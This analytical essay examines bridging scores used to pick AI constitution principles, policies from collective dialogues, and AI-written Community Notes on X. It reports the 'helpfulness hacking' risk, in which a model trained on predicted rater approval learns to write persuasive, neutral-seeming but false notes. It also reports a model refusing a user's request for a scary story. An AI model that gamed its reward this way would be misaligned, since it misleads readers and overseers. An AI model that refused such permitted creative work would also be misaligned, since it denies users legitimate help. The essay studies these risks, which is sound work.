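The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the public's statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group. They wanted a list of similar length to make training less risky and the comparison cleaner, and they say there was no particular "true" reference point. This cut-off therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's list. A designer who treated the score as evidence of quality would have set the cut-off by weighing false positives against false negatives, and one who treated it as a definition of consensus would have had to say how much agreement makes a consensus.

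Many statements also scored close to the cut-off. Each statement received about 139 votes on average, perhaps 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With so few votes, chance alone typically moves a score near the cut-off by about 0.05, more than twice the distance between the cut-off and the median. Many statements just above and just below the cut-off were therefore effectively tied, and an auditor should ask to see the ones that narrowly missed.

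The rejected statements included "AI should have emotion", which had little support anywhere. Two others failed because the groups disagreed on them. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put individual liberty above collective welfare.

The team merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, producing 75 principles, including "Choose the response that is most creative". It then trained one model on these and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, the model trained on the public's principles stayed experimental and was not open to the public.

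*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is not quite right, because the smaller group, about a third of the participants, could block any statement. But it fairly describes what happens to minorities that the software does not identify as a group. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, it passes, however strongly the other 15% object.

### Policies from collective dialogues

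In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI systems. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how one team wrote guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set of guidelines took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

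First, 250 to 300 Americans used the platform Remesh to read background material and type answers to open questions, such as how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. They then voted on one another's answers. Over a whole run, participants wrote around 5,000 answers and cast nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per answer. Since every dialogue had at least 250 people, in roughly nine in ten cases a statistical model had to predict whether a participant agreed with an answer.

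Konya and colleagues divided participants by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. An answer's bridging score was the lowest agreement rate in any of these groups, so an answer that 60% of the least favourable group accepted scored 0.60. Polis instead multiplies the agreement rates of groups that voted differently. Konya and colleagues chose their groups in advance, and some of those groups, such as men and women, may not usually disagree.

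The process had no fixed cut-off score. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, summarised the highest-scoring answers and drafted 30 to 40 clauses. The software matched each clause to the answer that best supported it, then multiplied that answer's bridging score by an estimate of how strongly the answer supported the clause. In the paper's example, a bridging score of 0.6 and a support estimate of 0.8 gave the clause a score of 0.48. The facilitators read the clauses ranked by this score and picked 7 to 15 that they found diverse, coherent and well supported.

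Experts then revised the clauses, another 250 to 300 people commented on them, and a final sample of 1,000 voted. Overall support for the three policies ranged from 75% to 81%, and support in the least favourable group ranged from 70% to 75%. In one substantial revision, doctors took an early medical clause that mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them and supplied a ranking that started with the guidelines of medical societies and ended with individual doctors' opinions. The resulting clause got 64% support, the second lowest in the medical policy.

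An example in the paper shows why the team wanted experts. Among the answers on vaccines, one said that the AI should rely heavily on sources such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Another said that "the vaccine" should not be taken until proper human studies had been conducted, although regulators require human trials before they approve a vaccine. Both had 55% agreement overall. Among the age, religious and gender groups in the example, the lowest rate was 49% for the first answer and 51% for the second, so the misleading answer would get the higher bridging score. The difference is tiny and based mostly on predicted votes, and the example doesn't show whether either answer scored high enough to be used. Still, a misleading answer can score about as well as a sound one.

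### Aligned and later projects

Energize AI, another team in OpenAI's programme, built a platform on which a "constitutional committee" of the public would write guidelines. In *Aligned*, Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report that 680 participants produced 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. That figure does not show whether opposed groups agreed. If it means that about 48 participants withheld support, and all of them belonged to a group of 68, only 29% of that group would have supported the guidelines. The paper's abstract mentions neither Community Notes nor any requirement that opposed groups agree.

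Later projects have still involved the public, but have not always used bridging. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which cites both Huang's and Konya's work, aims to combine public will with expert intelligence. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and looked for preferences that the crowd shared. OpenAI's staff turned disagreements with the document into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". This is closer to a public consultation than to bridging-based ranking, because most of a crowd can share a preference that lacks support across opposing groups.

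### How designers describe the score

The two projects with a documented score use much the same vocabulary, but they attach it to different things.

| Term | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | the name of the score itself, "group-aware consensus" | the score is a "proxy for consensus" |
| Acceptability | low polarisation reduces the risk that subgroups will reject the principles | "strong public support across demographic divides" |
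| Legitimacy | broad consensus is "crucial for the legitimacy and sustainability" of public input | biased facilitators could "harm process legitimacy" |
| Quality | left to tests of the trained model | a separate aim, left to experts |

Neither project claims that a high score marks a good rule, whereas Baxter claims that agreement between opponents picks out accurate notes in Community Notes. Konya and colleagues explicitly treat representativeness and quality as two separate axes in the search for a policy. Public input is supposed to make a policy more representative, and expert input is supposed to improve its quality, meaning that it is clear, unambiguous and reflects expert knowledge.

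Both projects nevertheless treat the score as indirect evidence of public opinion. Huang and colleagues discuss construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure, and they want to measure the public's preferences for how an AI behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* similarly describes a constitution that "better reflects the public's values". Anthropic reports that the team kept the statements that "passed a threshold of consensus within both groups". This is closer to using the score as a definition of consensus, since passing the threshold was the only requirement for inclusion.

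These projects therefore adopt part of the evidential reading, since they use the score as a sign of what people think. It is harder to tell whether the score is also a sign of anything more.

### Whether the rule is right

Suppose most landlords and most tenants agree that an AI should not help landlords find out their tenants' religion. The argument from opposed biases has some force here. The rule puts landlords at some disadvantage, so a plausible explanation for why they accept it is that they think it is fair. Their agreement is some evidence that the rule is impartial between the two groups.

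A rule can be impartial between the voters and still be wrong. Both groups might accept a rule that harms people who did not vote, such as foreigners or future generations. To know how strong the evidence is, someone would also have to measure how much more often the disadvantaged side accepts right rules than wrong ones. That would take a list of right and wrong rules that both sides accept as a test, and having such a list would make the vote unnecessary.

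The closest these projects come to an outside standard is a comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare every clause of the final policies with every article of the Declaration. GPT-4 found no conflicts, but it classed 73–87% of the pairs as unrelated, so most of the comparisons could not have distinguished a good clause from a bad one. The team also did not run the comparison on the low-scoring answers. If those conflicted with the Declaration just as rarely, the lack of conflicts would not be evidence that bridging selects better clauses.

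The designers do not aim for moral truth. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that people widely hold to be fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines.

### Whether the public would accept it

Acceptance can be clearly and independently checked by asking other members of the affected public, or by watching how they respond once the rule is in force. Predicting acceptance is ordinary sampling, so the argument from opposed biases adds little here. A survey of Republicans predicts what other Republicans will say whether or not Republicans are biased.

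Bridging can still improve the prediction when the sample does not match the public. Suppose 95% of one camp and 40% of the other accept a rule about political jokes, while 78% of each camp accept a rule about citing sources. In a sample that draws 80% of its members from the first camp, the rule about jokes gets 84% support and the rule about sources gets 78%. If the two camps are equally large in the country, support for the rule about jokes is only 67.5% there, so the rule about sources is more popular. The bridging score would have ranked the rule about sources first even in the lopsided sample, because it does not depend on the camps' sizes.

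Konya and colleagues ran a reasonable test of acceptance by asking a further 1,000 people to vote on the finished text. On vaccines, the hardest topic politically, 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported the policy. But the vote did not compare the policy with an alternative. A policy built from the answers with the highest overall agreement might have done equally well, in which case the bridging step would have added nothing. Huang and colleagues do not describe a vote on their finished constitution.

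People can also agree to a sentence without accepting what follows from it. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable". Almost anyone can agree to these, even if they want quite different chatbots. The medical clauses were more specific, and none had more than 81% support.

### Whether people would keep it after reflection

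A rule might be popular only because people have not thought about it. Revel and Pénigaud describe an established way to test this, the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polling. It surveys a random sample of people, informs them and lets them discuss the issue, then surveys them again to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. Revel and Pénigaud add that few of the newer tools invite participants to reflect.

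The argument from opposed biases carries over to some extent. Some people support a rule out of loyalty, voting for whatever their own side seems to favour, and reflection may weaken that support. A rule with support on both sides depends less on loyalty, so it has less support to lose in this way. But both groups may approve a rule because neither has seen how it affects a chatbot, and the score cannot distinguish this shared ignorance from considered agreement.

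One principle in the public constitution is "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked the model trained on that constitution for a very scary story about death, it declined, replying that it did not feel comfortable providing one. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. People who voted for the principle were probably not thinking of users who ask for scary stories. An easy way to test the principle would be to show voters both responses and let them vote again, and Huang and colleagues suggest giving participants examples of model behaviour.

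*Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes looking for outcomes that people with different principles agree on, which legal scholars call incompletely theorised agreement. Voters would then judge particular responses without having to agree on the reasons. A bridging score would work as well on responses as on principles, and voters could at least see what they were approving.

The collective dialogues included some reflection. In several of them, the team asked a question before and after the exercise. The share of participants who thought the public had useful insights into AI behaviour rose every time. Support for a policy also rose every time after participants judged its clauses one by one. Konya and colleagues call this basic evidence that views changed through deliberation. The changes show that opinions were not settled, which is a reason to distrust the first vote, but they don't show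 that the second vote would last. There was no control group, and people who have just approved a dozen clauses may feel obliged to approve the whole policy.

Repeated votes over months would better test whether a high bridging score is evidence of considered support. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for continually developing a constitution, with national AI models in mind. If the same public voted again on the same rules, an auditor could see which rules kept their support. Rules with high bridging scores should keep it longer if the score is evidence of considered support.

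### Whether it trains a better model

This is the only candidate besides acceptance that anyone has tested in an experiment. Huang and colleagues compared the two models on standard tests. The model trained on the public's principles scored about the same as the other on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). It showed less bias in all nine categories of a benchmark of social stereotypes, including disability, where the public's principles were more specific than Anthropic's.

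Although the public model was trained on the public's principles, its answers to opinion questions were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the whole political spectrum. The team thinks its principles about impartiality made it decline to answer more often. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The paper's text reports that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution was slightly less harmful, a difference that was only just statistically significant, but its table labels the same figures as harmfulness instead of harmlessness, which would reverse the result.

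The experiment did not test the bridging score. The two constitutions differed in their authors, wording and number of principles, and the public's principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Any of these differences could explain the lower bias. A proper test would train one model on the statements with the highest bridging scores, another on those with the highest overall agreement, and a third on a random selection from all 275. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for building and testing constitutions, included in its pool of candidates both the 20 public statements that drew the most agreement and the 20 that drew the most disagreement. The test needs a similar pool, because comparing only popular statements cannot show whether popularity helps.

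There is little reason to expect a rule's bridging score to predict the result of training a model on it. A mayor's critic who doubts a note about the police budget can check the budget, but someone voting on "The AI should be kind" cannot see how that rule would change a model over thousands of training steps. The effects of training cannot influence votes cast before it starts, so the argument from opposed biases does not apply. A developer who wants to know which rules train better models should train models on them and test the results. Rewarding a model directly for text that bridges, the subject of the next section, at least lets raters judge what the model writes.

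### Acceptance as the standard itself

For many rules, a bridging score is good evidence that people accept them, but weak or untested evidence of anything more. Someone who treats bridging as a definition of consensus can reply that acceptance is enough.

The argument starts with a company that has to give its chatbot one default manner for millions of people who disagree. Some want it to stay neutral on moral questions, and others want it to condemn what they consider wrong. No test settles who is right, but whatever the chatbot does will affect people who had no part in the decision. Any rule the company picks for its own reasons is an imposition on those who reject it. But if each of the opposed camps accepts a rule, the company can justify it to each of them without deciding who is right. On this view, acceptance by opposed groups is what makes a rule fit to impose, rather than evidence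 of some further property that does.

Konya and colleagues took their method partly from peace negotiations. In such negotiations, a ceasefire line is the right one to observe because both armies accepted it, not because it is accurate, and a better-drawn line that one side rejected would not work. Huang and colleagues make a related point when they offer their own procedure as one approach to a fair process, since every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. This is close to Rawls's fair bets, where the conditions of the betting justify whatever result it produces.

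The argument is strongest for rules that mainly affect the people who accepted them, such as how friendly a chatbot should be or how readily it should offer opinions. It is weaker for rules that also depend on facts. A clause telling an assistant to prefer medical journals to drug companies' information got 77% support, but that support would not make the clause good if the journals turned out to be less reliable. The argument is weaker still for rules that protect other people. In the policy on wars, 90% supported a clause telling the assistant to refuse to share information on making weapons when someone could use it to hurt people. A developer would have had good reason to keep that clause even if both parties had rejected it.

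The definition also doesn't settle cases where the groups disagree. If no note passes on X, the post appears without one. But a chatbot with no rule about liberty and the common good will still answer a question about compulsory vaccination, and its answer will come from the rest of its training, which the company controls. The bridging score removed the two statements that would have settled that trade-off. Huang and colleagues say they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a decision may be necessary where no consensus exists, and suggest replacing the bridging score with a simple count of approvals in such cases.

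Even where both groups accept every principle, they have not accepted the principles as a set. The public constitution favours both responses that go along with questions "without filter" and responses that are least harmful, but no participant voted on which should prevail when the two conflict. The collective dialogues have an advantage here because the final sample voted on each policy as a whole.

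### Who votes and which groups count

If a rule is fit to impose because opposed groups accept it, it matters whose acceptance counts. Huang and colleagues say that they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, but according to the paper's appendix, they admitted only people who had recently discussed it with friends or family and had also read news about it. The screen was a sensible way to get clean data, since unscreened volunteers had submitted more spam, but it is hard to defend as a way to decide who may consent to a rule. People who never talk about chatbots will still meet them at their bank or doctor's surgery. The sample also left out everyone outside the United States, and the survey company's tools could not balance it by race. Huang and colleagues accept that it cannot represent everyone whom language models affect.

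In the collective dialogues, about 7% of the final samples were Hispanic, compared with 19% of Americans, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general. The team made sure that every group had at least 100 members, which kept a few people's votes from dominating the score but meant that a minority smaller than a tenth of the sample could not have its own group. The results did not list Hispanic participants separately, so the score might hardly have changed even if most of them had opposed a policy.

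Sampling noise also lowers a score based on the lowest support among many groups. If true support were 78% in each of 19 groups of 100 people, the lowest observed figure would be about 70% by chance alone. The real groups overlapped and most were larger, so the effect was smaller, but part of the gap between overall and bridging support is probably noise. Adding more groups will usually lower the score further, even if no group objects.

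The formula also changes the result. For each of the three policies from the collective dialogues, the table shows support among Democrats multiplied by support among Republicans, with the parties treated as the two opinion groups that Polis might have found.

| Policy | Democrats | Republicans | Lowest of all groups | Product of the two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 78% | 74% | 70% | 0.58 |
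| Wars and conflicts | 85% | 77% | 75% | 0.65 |
| Vaccine information | 87% | 72% | 72% | 0.63 |

Konya and colleagues present all three policies as successful common ground, but none would have reached the 0.723 that Huang and colleagues required for a statement to become part of the constitution. Voting on a whole policy differs from voting on one short statement, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much "consensus" depends on the project that measures it.

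Konya and colleagues say that their score captures only a narrow notion of consensus, ignores the size of groups, and is "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment". They offer a more general formula with two parameters, which set how much weight the least favourable groups get and how much group size matters. One setting gives overall agreement, and another gives the lowest agreement of any group. They say that it is an open question which setting to use, and that the answer may vary with the situation. On the evidential reading, a designer could try several settings and keep the one that best predicts acceptance in a fresh sample. On the definitional reading, each setting defines a different consensus, so someone has to choose one before anyone votes and give reasons that the losing groups could accept.

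Polis forms its groups from the votes, so it needs no list of demographic categories, but this brings in the instability described earlier. The statements also influence which divide appears. Democracy Technologies reports that the two groups in the Anthropic experiment split most clearly over statements such as one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. The researchers had written that statement as one of the 21 opening statements. A different opening set, about jobs or children's use of chatbots for example, might have revealed a different divide and given a different minority the power to block. Yet Gelauff counts the paper on the experiment among those that present Polis's groups as a finding about the public.

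The editing raises a similar problem, because nobody voted on the final wording of the merged principles. One of them can't even be traced to its votes in the published record, because the paper's list of merged statements, apparently by mistake, gives the principle about accepting all kinds of people the same source statements as the principle about asking users for clarification. A careful paraphrase loses little if the score is evidence of what people want, but if acceptance is what entitles a developer to impose a rule, people need to have accepted the rule as written.

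## Training models on bridging scores

People who vote on a constitution judge its sentences rather than the answers a model will later give. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose training a model on people's judgments of the notes it writes. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It adapts a common training method in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly.

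### The loop

1. A language model chooses a post that may mislead people, researches it and drafts a note.
2. The draft joins the same pool as human-written notes, and contributors rate it. Only human ratings decide whether it appears.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from past ratings to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a new draft.
4. The developer combines those predictions into an expected note intercept, the bridging score that Community Notes uses.
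5. Training adjusts the writing model so that its drafts earn higher expected intercepts, and the adjusted model goes back to step 1.

Training uses a reward model because it needs scores for far more drafts than volunteers could rate. People still make the final decision about what readers see, but the model being trained learns from predictions of their ratings.

Li and colleagues describe a research agenda but report no experiment. X has since built something close to what they describe. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own AI writer uses a version of Grok that X's team trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful. The team does not describe the training method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reward was an expected intercept.

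*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a different method, which trains a model on citations to judge which of two items a research community received better. That reward measures popularity and doesn't require approval from people who usually disagree.

### AI writers on X

X opened note writing to AI in July 2025, and anyone could sign up. X labels AI notes, scores them the same way as human notes, and accepts them only from AI writers that have earned the right to submit them, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that X cannot see how a developer built an AI writer.

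To earn that right, a writer must pass three automated checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The third check uses a model called ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. None of the checks tests whether a note is true.

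After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the notes raters accepted minus those they rejected, as a share of its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Developers therefore have a strong reason to optimise for the bridging score even if they never train a model on it. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the entry test, 32 had submitted notes to raters and 19 were still active.

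Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own AI writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to appear as everyone else's.

Comparisons of AI and human notes have produced mixed results. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted every note over seven months for the R Street Institute think tank. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

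| Data | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*: all notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker: one AI writer, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two rows probably make the AI writers look better than they are. They can write only about posts that users have flagged in some way, and a failed note reduces their quota, so they pick posts where a note is likely to succeed. People can write about any post, including ones they think are accurate.

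Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias, in favor of the human notes. X sent posts to their AI writer only after enough users had flagged them, so the human note came first in 66% of the cases where a post had both kinds. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22, and the penalty on the intercept keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low. To adjust for this, Li and Bakker recomputed the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a mean intercept of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. Slightly more AI notes than human notes would have appeared, but that difference was not statistically significant.

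The advantage of AI notes also varied with raters' politics. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 100 and "not helpful" as 0, Li and Bakker's model estimates that left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes almost ten points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about one point higher.

### When the score becomes the target

A bridging score is evidence of accuracy only because, among the notes people wrote, accurate ones won joint approval more often. Training a model on the score changes which notes get written, because it pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, and better research is only one way to do that. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model could learn to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but are wrong, and could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. They also expect a simple version of the method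 to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, in which case the developer would be training the model towards the blandness criticised earlier.

Since February 2026, Grok has drafted Collaborative Notes on X and revised them in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined 285 revisions that took up at least one suggestion. Revisions that took up a challenge to the main claim gained about 0.085 on the intercept, and those that took up a formatting edit gained 0.081. Neither criticism of sources nor the verifiability of a suggestion had a clear effect. The sample is small and suggestions were not randomly assigned, but in these revisions a model rewarded for the intercept would have received about as much reward for a formatting edit as for addressing a challenge to the main claim.

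The reasons raters gave are consistent with this. Purnell's figures, when combined, imply that raters rejected the note and called it incorrect in about 10 of every 100 ratings of AI notes, compared with 11 for human notes. They rejected the note as argumentative or biased in about 7 of every 100 ratings of AI notes, compared with 12 for human notes. So most of the AI writers' advantage on these two complaints is in tone. These figures can't show how accurate either kind of note is, because raters can miss errors and some call a note incorrect because they dislike it.

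The choice of scoring formula matters more in training than in ranking. Suppose 90% of the left and 30% of the right would approve of a draft. The note intercept behaves roughly like an average, so ten more points of approval add about the same reward on either side, and the model will learn to win over whichever side is easier to persuade. With a product, as in Polis, ten more points add 0.03 on the left and 0.09 on the right. A developer who wants the model to learn to persuade the reluctant side should therefore prefer the product, or the approval rate of the least favourable group.

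The reward model adds its own errors, because it estimates the intercept, which is itself an estimate of a note's quality. Suppose a model's drafts for one post would get intercepts from real raters with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the reward model's predictions have independent errors with the same standard deviation. If the developer keeps the draft with the highest predicted intercept out of three, its predicted intercept will average 0.37 and its real intercept 0.31. With a hundred drafts, the averages will be 0.60 and 0.43.

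Selection still helps here, since 0.43 is above the publication threshold and the average draft is well below it. But half of the apparent gain is error. Training searches much more widely than selection does and can produce drafts unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the model's errors may be larger.

Human raters can expose that gap. If they rate the published draft and its score is 0.43 instead of 0.60, the developer can retrain the reward model on the new ratings. But this doesn't correct the raters' own mistakes. If a smooth but mistaken note persuades them, their approval counts as a success in training, and the reward model learns to predict it accurately.

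### What raters never see

X's writer also uses predictions to decide which notes to submit to raters. In June 2026, it took candidate posts from feeds of different sizes. In the largest feed, a model that predicts which posts will get a successful note filtered out 83% of the posts, including about a quarter of the feed's posts on which a human-written note succeeded. The writer then drafted notes for 76,787 posts but submitted notes on only 8,981, mostly because other models predicted that raters would not accept the rest.

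After a note is posted, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to succeed. The model can delete a note after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough, so people whose ratings might have changed the outcome may never see it.

These filters are meant to save volunteers' scarce time, and X's AI writer used only 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of visible notes. But human control then amounts to a veto over notes that have already passed the filter. People can still write their own note on a post the AI skipped, and 30% of the posts with a successful note had no AI proposal. The predictions would do more damage if human writers lost interest, which Li and colleagues list as a concern.

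Deletion also distorts the record, because a note that its writer withdraws early never receives the label "not helpful". An auditor should therefore count withdrawn notes together with rejected ones, as X's team does in its own comparison.

### Safeguards and outside checks

Li and colleagues' main safeguard is that only people rate notes. They also suggest rewarding drafts for novel style or framing as well as for predicted score. That should reduce blandness, but an original note can still be false. Their idea of having one AI attack a note and its sources while another defends it would protect accuracy more directly, because raters could judge the argument before voting. They would also verify that each rater is a distinct person, and might adjust the scoring so that polish doesn't outweigh substance.

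Li and Bakker provide a partial outside check on the notes by looking at the sources they cite. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades publishers, rates factual reporting from 0 to 5. On that scale, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' 3.21. A second set of ratings also favoured the AI writer. However, the graders covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the human ones. The human writers often linked to posts on X, which can be the best evidence when a note says that a video is old. Li and Bakker did not train their writer on bridging scores, so the result is only weak evidence of what RLCF would do.

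X's team judges its AI writer by how many notes appear, how many people view them and how many ratings they use up. It doesn't report having fact-checked a sample. The team cites the *JAMA* study, in which experts found 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes date from before X admitted AI writers. Even if the figure was right for human authors, it isn't evidence that notes are accurate when their authors select drafts by predicted approval.

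X already has part of what a better test would need. On a random 10% of posts, its writer could submit two notes, one from the version of Grok trained on Community Notes data and one from the general version. Fact-checkers could judge these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If the trained model's notes scored higher with raters but were no more accurate, the training would have increased only approval. The two versions also work from different instructions, so a clean experiment would have to use the same instructions for both.

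The check should also look for errors that AI writers share. X's AI writer runs on Grok, and Li and Bakker's used Grok for its research. In their sample, 2.6% of the human-written notes also cited Grok. If Grok gets a date wrong, the same mistake could reach two competing drafts and a rater who asks Grok to check them.

### The reading that training needs

Training on a bridging score makes sense if the score is evidence of helpfulness. A developer can then treat the reward as a proxy and stop using it when it fails. This requires fresh ratings to correct the reward model and regular blind fact-checks of published, withdrawn and never-submitted notes. If predicted scores climb for three months while the share of accurate notes stays flat, more training on the same reward will not help readers.

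If bridging scores define consensus, the reward cannot establish consensus by itself, because it only predicts how people would vote. This objection is not a serious problem for X's system, because people rate each note before it appears.

The objection applies fully once such a model writes for readers directly. Li and colleagues suggest that Community Notes could become a foundation for "pluralistic AI alignment", meaning AI that serves people with differing values. A chatbot trained this way would answer private questions, and no panel of opposed raters would vote on each answer before the user read it, so its developer could not call any particular answer the consensus. On the evidential reading, the developer could still claim that the answers tend to be ones people across a divide find helpful, and could support the claim by having people from both sides rate a sample.

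## Deciding when designers may overrule a bridging result

A note can score well on Community Notes and still be wrong, so X needs a policy for such notes. X promises in its *Introduction* to the programme that "X doesn't choose what shows up, the people do", and that it does not moderate notes unless they break its rules. No employee picks which notes appear, but X's engineers have written several rules that hide notes the intercept alone would show. Each of these rules is an override, a designer's decision to depart from what the bridging score alone would select.

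### The overrides Community Notes already has

A note normally appears once its intercept reaches 0.40, but it needs 0.50 if enough of the raters who reject it tick the same reason, such as poor sources. In the earlier examples with ten ratings, the plain budget note had an intercept of 0.64 and would still appear at the higher threshold. The note approved by all five raters on one side and one of five on the other had 0.44 and would not.

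Another rule uses complaints from people who would normally like the note. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the technical documentation, X raises the threshold when "incorrect" ratings are "surprisingly popular" among raters who the model predicted would not give them. If the signal is strong enough, X blocks the note.

The argument from opposed biases explains why such complaints deserve extra weight. Suppose the mayor's supporters mark a flattering note as incorrect 2% of the time when it is accurate and 10% when it is not, while opponents do so 30% and 60% of the time. A supporter's complaint is five times as likely if the note is wrong as if it is accurate, and an opponent's is only twice as likely. If both sides' approval had made the note 85% likely to be accurate, one complaint from a supporter would lower that to 53%, and one from an opponent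 would lower it to 74%.

X also blocks a note when raters with opposed viewpoints agree that its sources or accuracy are at fault. This rule applies bridging to complaints, so it misses mistakes that raters on both sides share, just as bridging applied to approval does.

Another filter uses ratings from people whom X invites at random. Contributors otherwise choose what to rate, which lets an organised group pick its targets. An auditor should check how many invited ratings the filter needs, because small random samples are noisy. If 60% of all contributors would approve of a note, a majority of a random panel of five would reject it 32% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 25 would reject it 15% of the time.

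X can also postpone a note. In March 2025, every note that met the standard had to wait at least 30 minutes, and a statistical model could extend the wait to 180 minutes if it predicted that the note would later lose its helpful status. X specified that this model could only delay a note and that the bridging model determined its final status.

X reports that professional reviewers in its pilot rated most notes highly for accuracy and rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate. X uses these reviews and user surveys to test its formula and monitor the system, but it leaves the status of individual notes to the raters. A reviewer who finds a wrong date in a published note cannot take the note down.

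### Five kinds of override

Overrides differ in what they change, and the two readings of a bridging score permit different ones.

| Override | If the score is evidence of quality | If the score defines the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the measurement | Permitted if the repaired score predicts quality better | Permitted if the repair restores the vote that the designer promised |
| Rejecting a selected item | Permitted with good enough evidence that the item fails the standard | The designer may decline to act on the item but cannot deny that it is the consensus |
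| Adding a rejected item | Permitted with good enough evidence that the item meets the standard | The designer may act on the item but cannot call it the consensus |
| Applying a legal or rights limit | Permitted whatever the score | Permitted as a limit on action; the stronger form needs the limit in the terms of the vote |
| Changing the formula after seeing results | Permitted if the new formula does better on fresh items | Permitted for later votes only |

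Under the stronger form of the definitional reading, designers may reject or add items only if the vote was faulty, which is stricter than the table suggests.

### Repairing the measurement

Removing raters for their opinions is harder to justify than removing duplicate accounts, since no one is entitled to two votes. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, another page of X's documentation, describes a penalty in the matching test that raters must pass before the model's second run. The system subtracts 10 from a rater's matches for each note they rated helpful that raters across viewpoints strongly agreed was abusive. To pass, a rater needs the remaining matches to make up at least 66% of the ratings compared.

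A rater with 27 matches out of 30 scores 0.90. If that rater has approved one abusive note, the score falls to 17/30, or 0.57, and their ratings stop counting. Even a rater who has matched every label needs at least 30 ratings to keep counting after one such approval.

If the score is treated as evidence of quality, this rule is justified when people who approve of abusive notes are also worse judges of other notes, which fact-checkers could test on a sample. If the score instead defines the contributors' consensus, the rule needs a different justification, because excluding people from the vote over one opinion is more like disqualifying a voter than correcting a count. X could defend the rule as a condition of membership that contributors knew about in advance.

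Asking more people to rate a note is a less contentious fix. An author on X who disagrees with a note can request additional review. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion*, authors on Meta's platforms cannot appeal a note, but Meta is exploring a way to let them request more ratings. This is compatible with both readings, because extra ratings improve the evidence and make the vote more complete.

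### Rejecting an item that the score selected

In the earlier example, approval from both sides gave odds of 5.6 to 1, or an 85% chance, that a note was accurate. Suppose a professional reviewer calls one of these notes false, and she is right 80% of the time about accurate and inaccurate notes alike. She calls 80% of inaccurate notes false and 20% of accurate ones, so her verdict is four times as likely if the note is inaccurate. Dividing 5.6 by 4 leaves odds of 1.4 to 1, so the note still has a 58% chance of being accurate.

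When a reviewer who is right 90% of the time rejects a note, the odds that the note is true are divided by nine. Odds of 5.6 to 1 become 0.62 to 1, so the note is only 38% likely to be true. A rejection from the 80% reviewer is much more likely to be right where shared mistakes have weakened the evidence from joint approval. If the odds start at 2.2 to 1, her rejection leaves the note 36% likely to be true.

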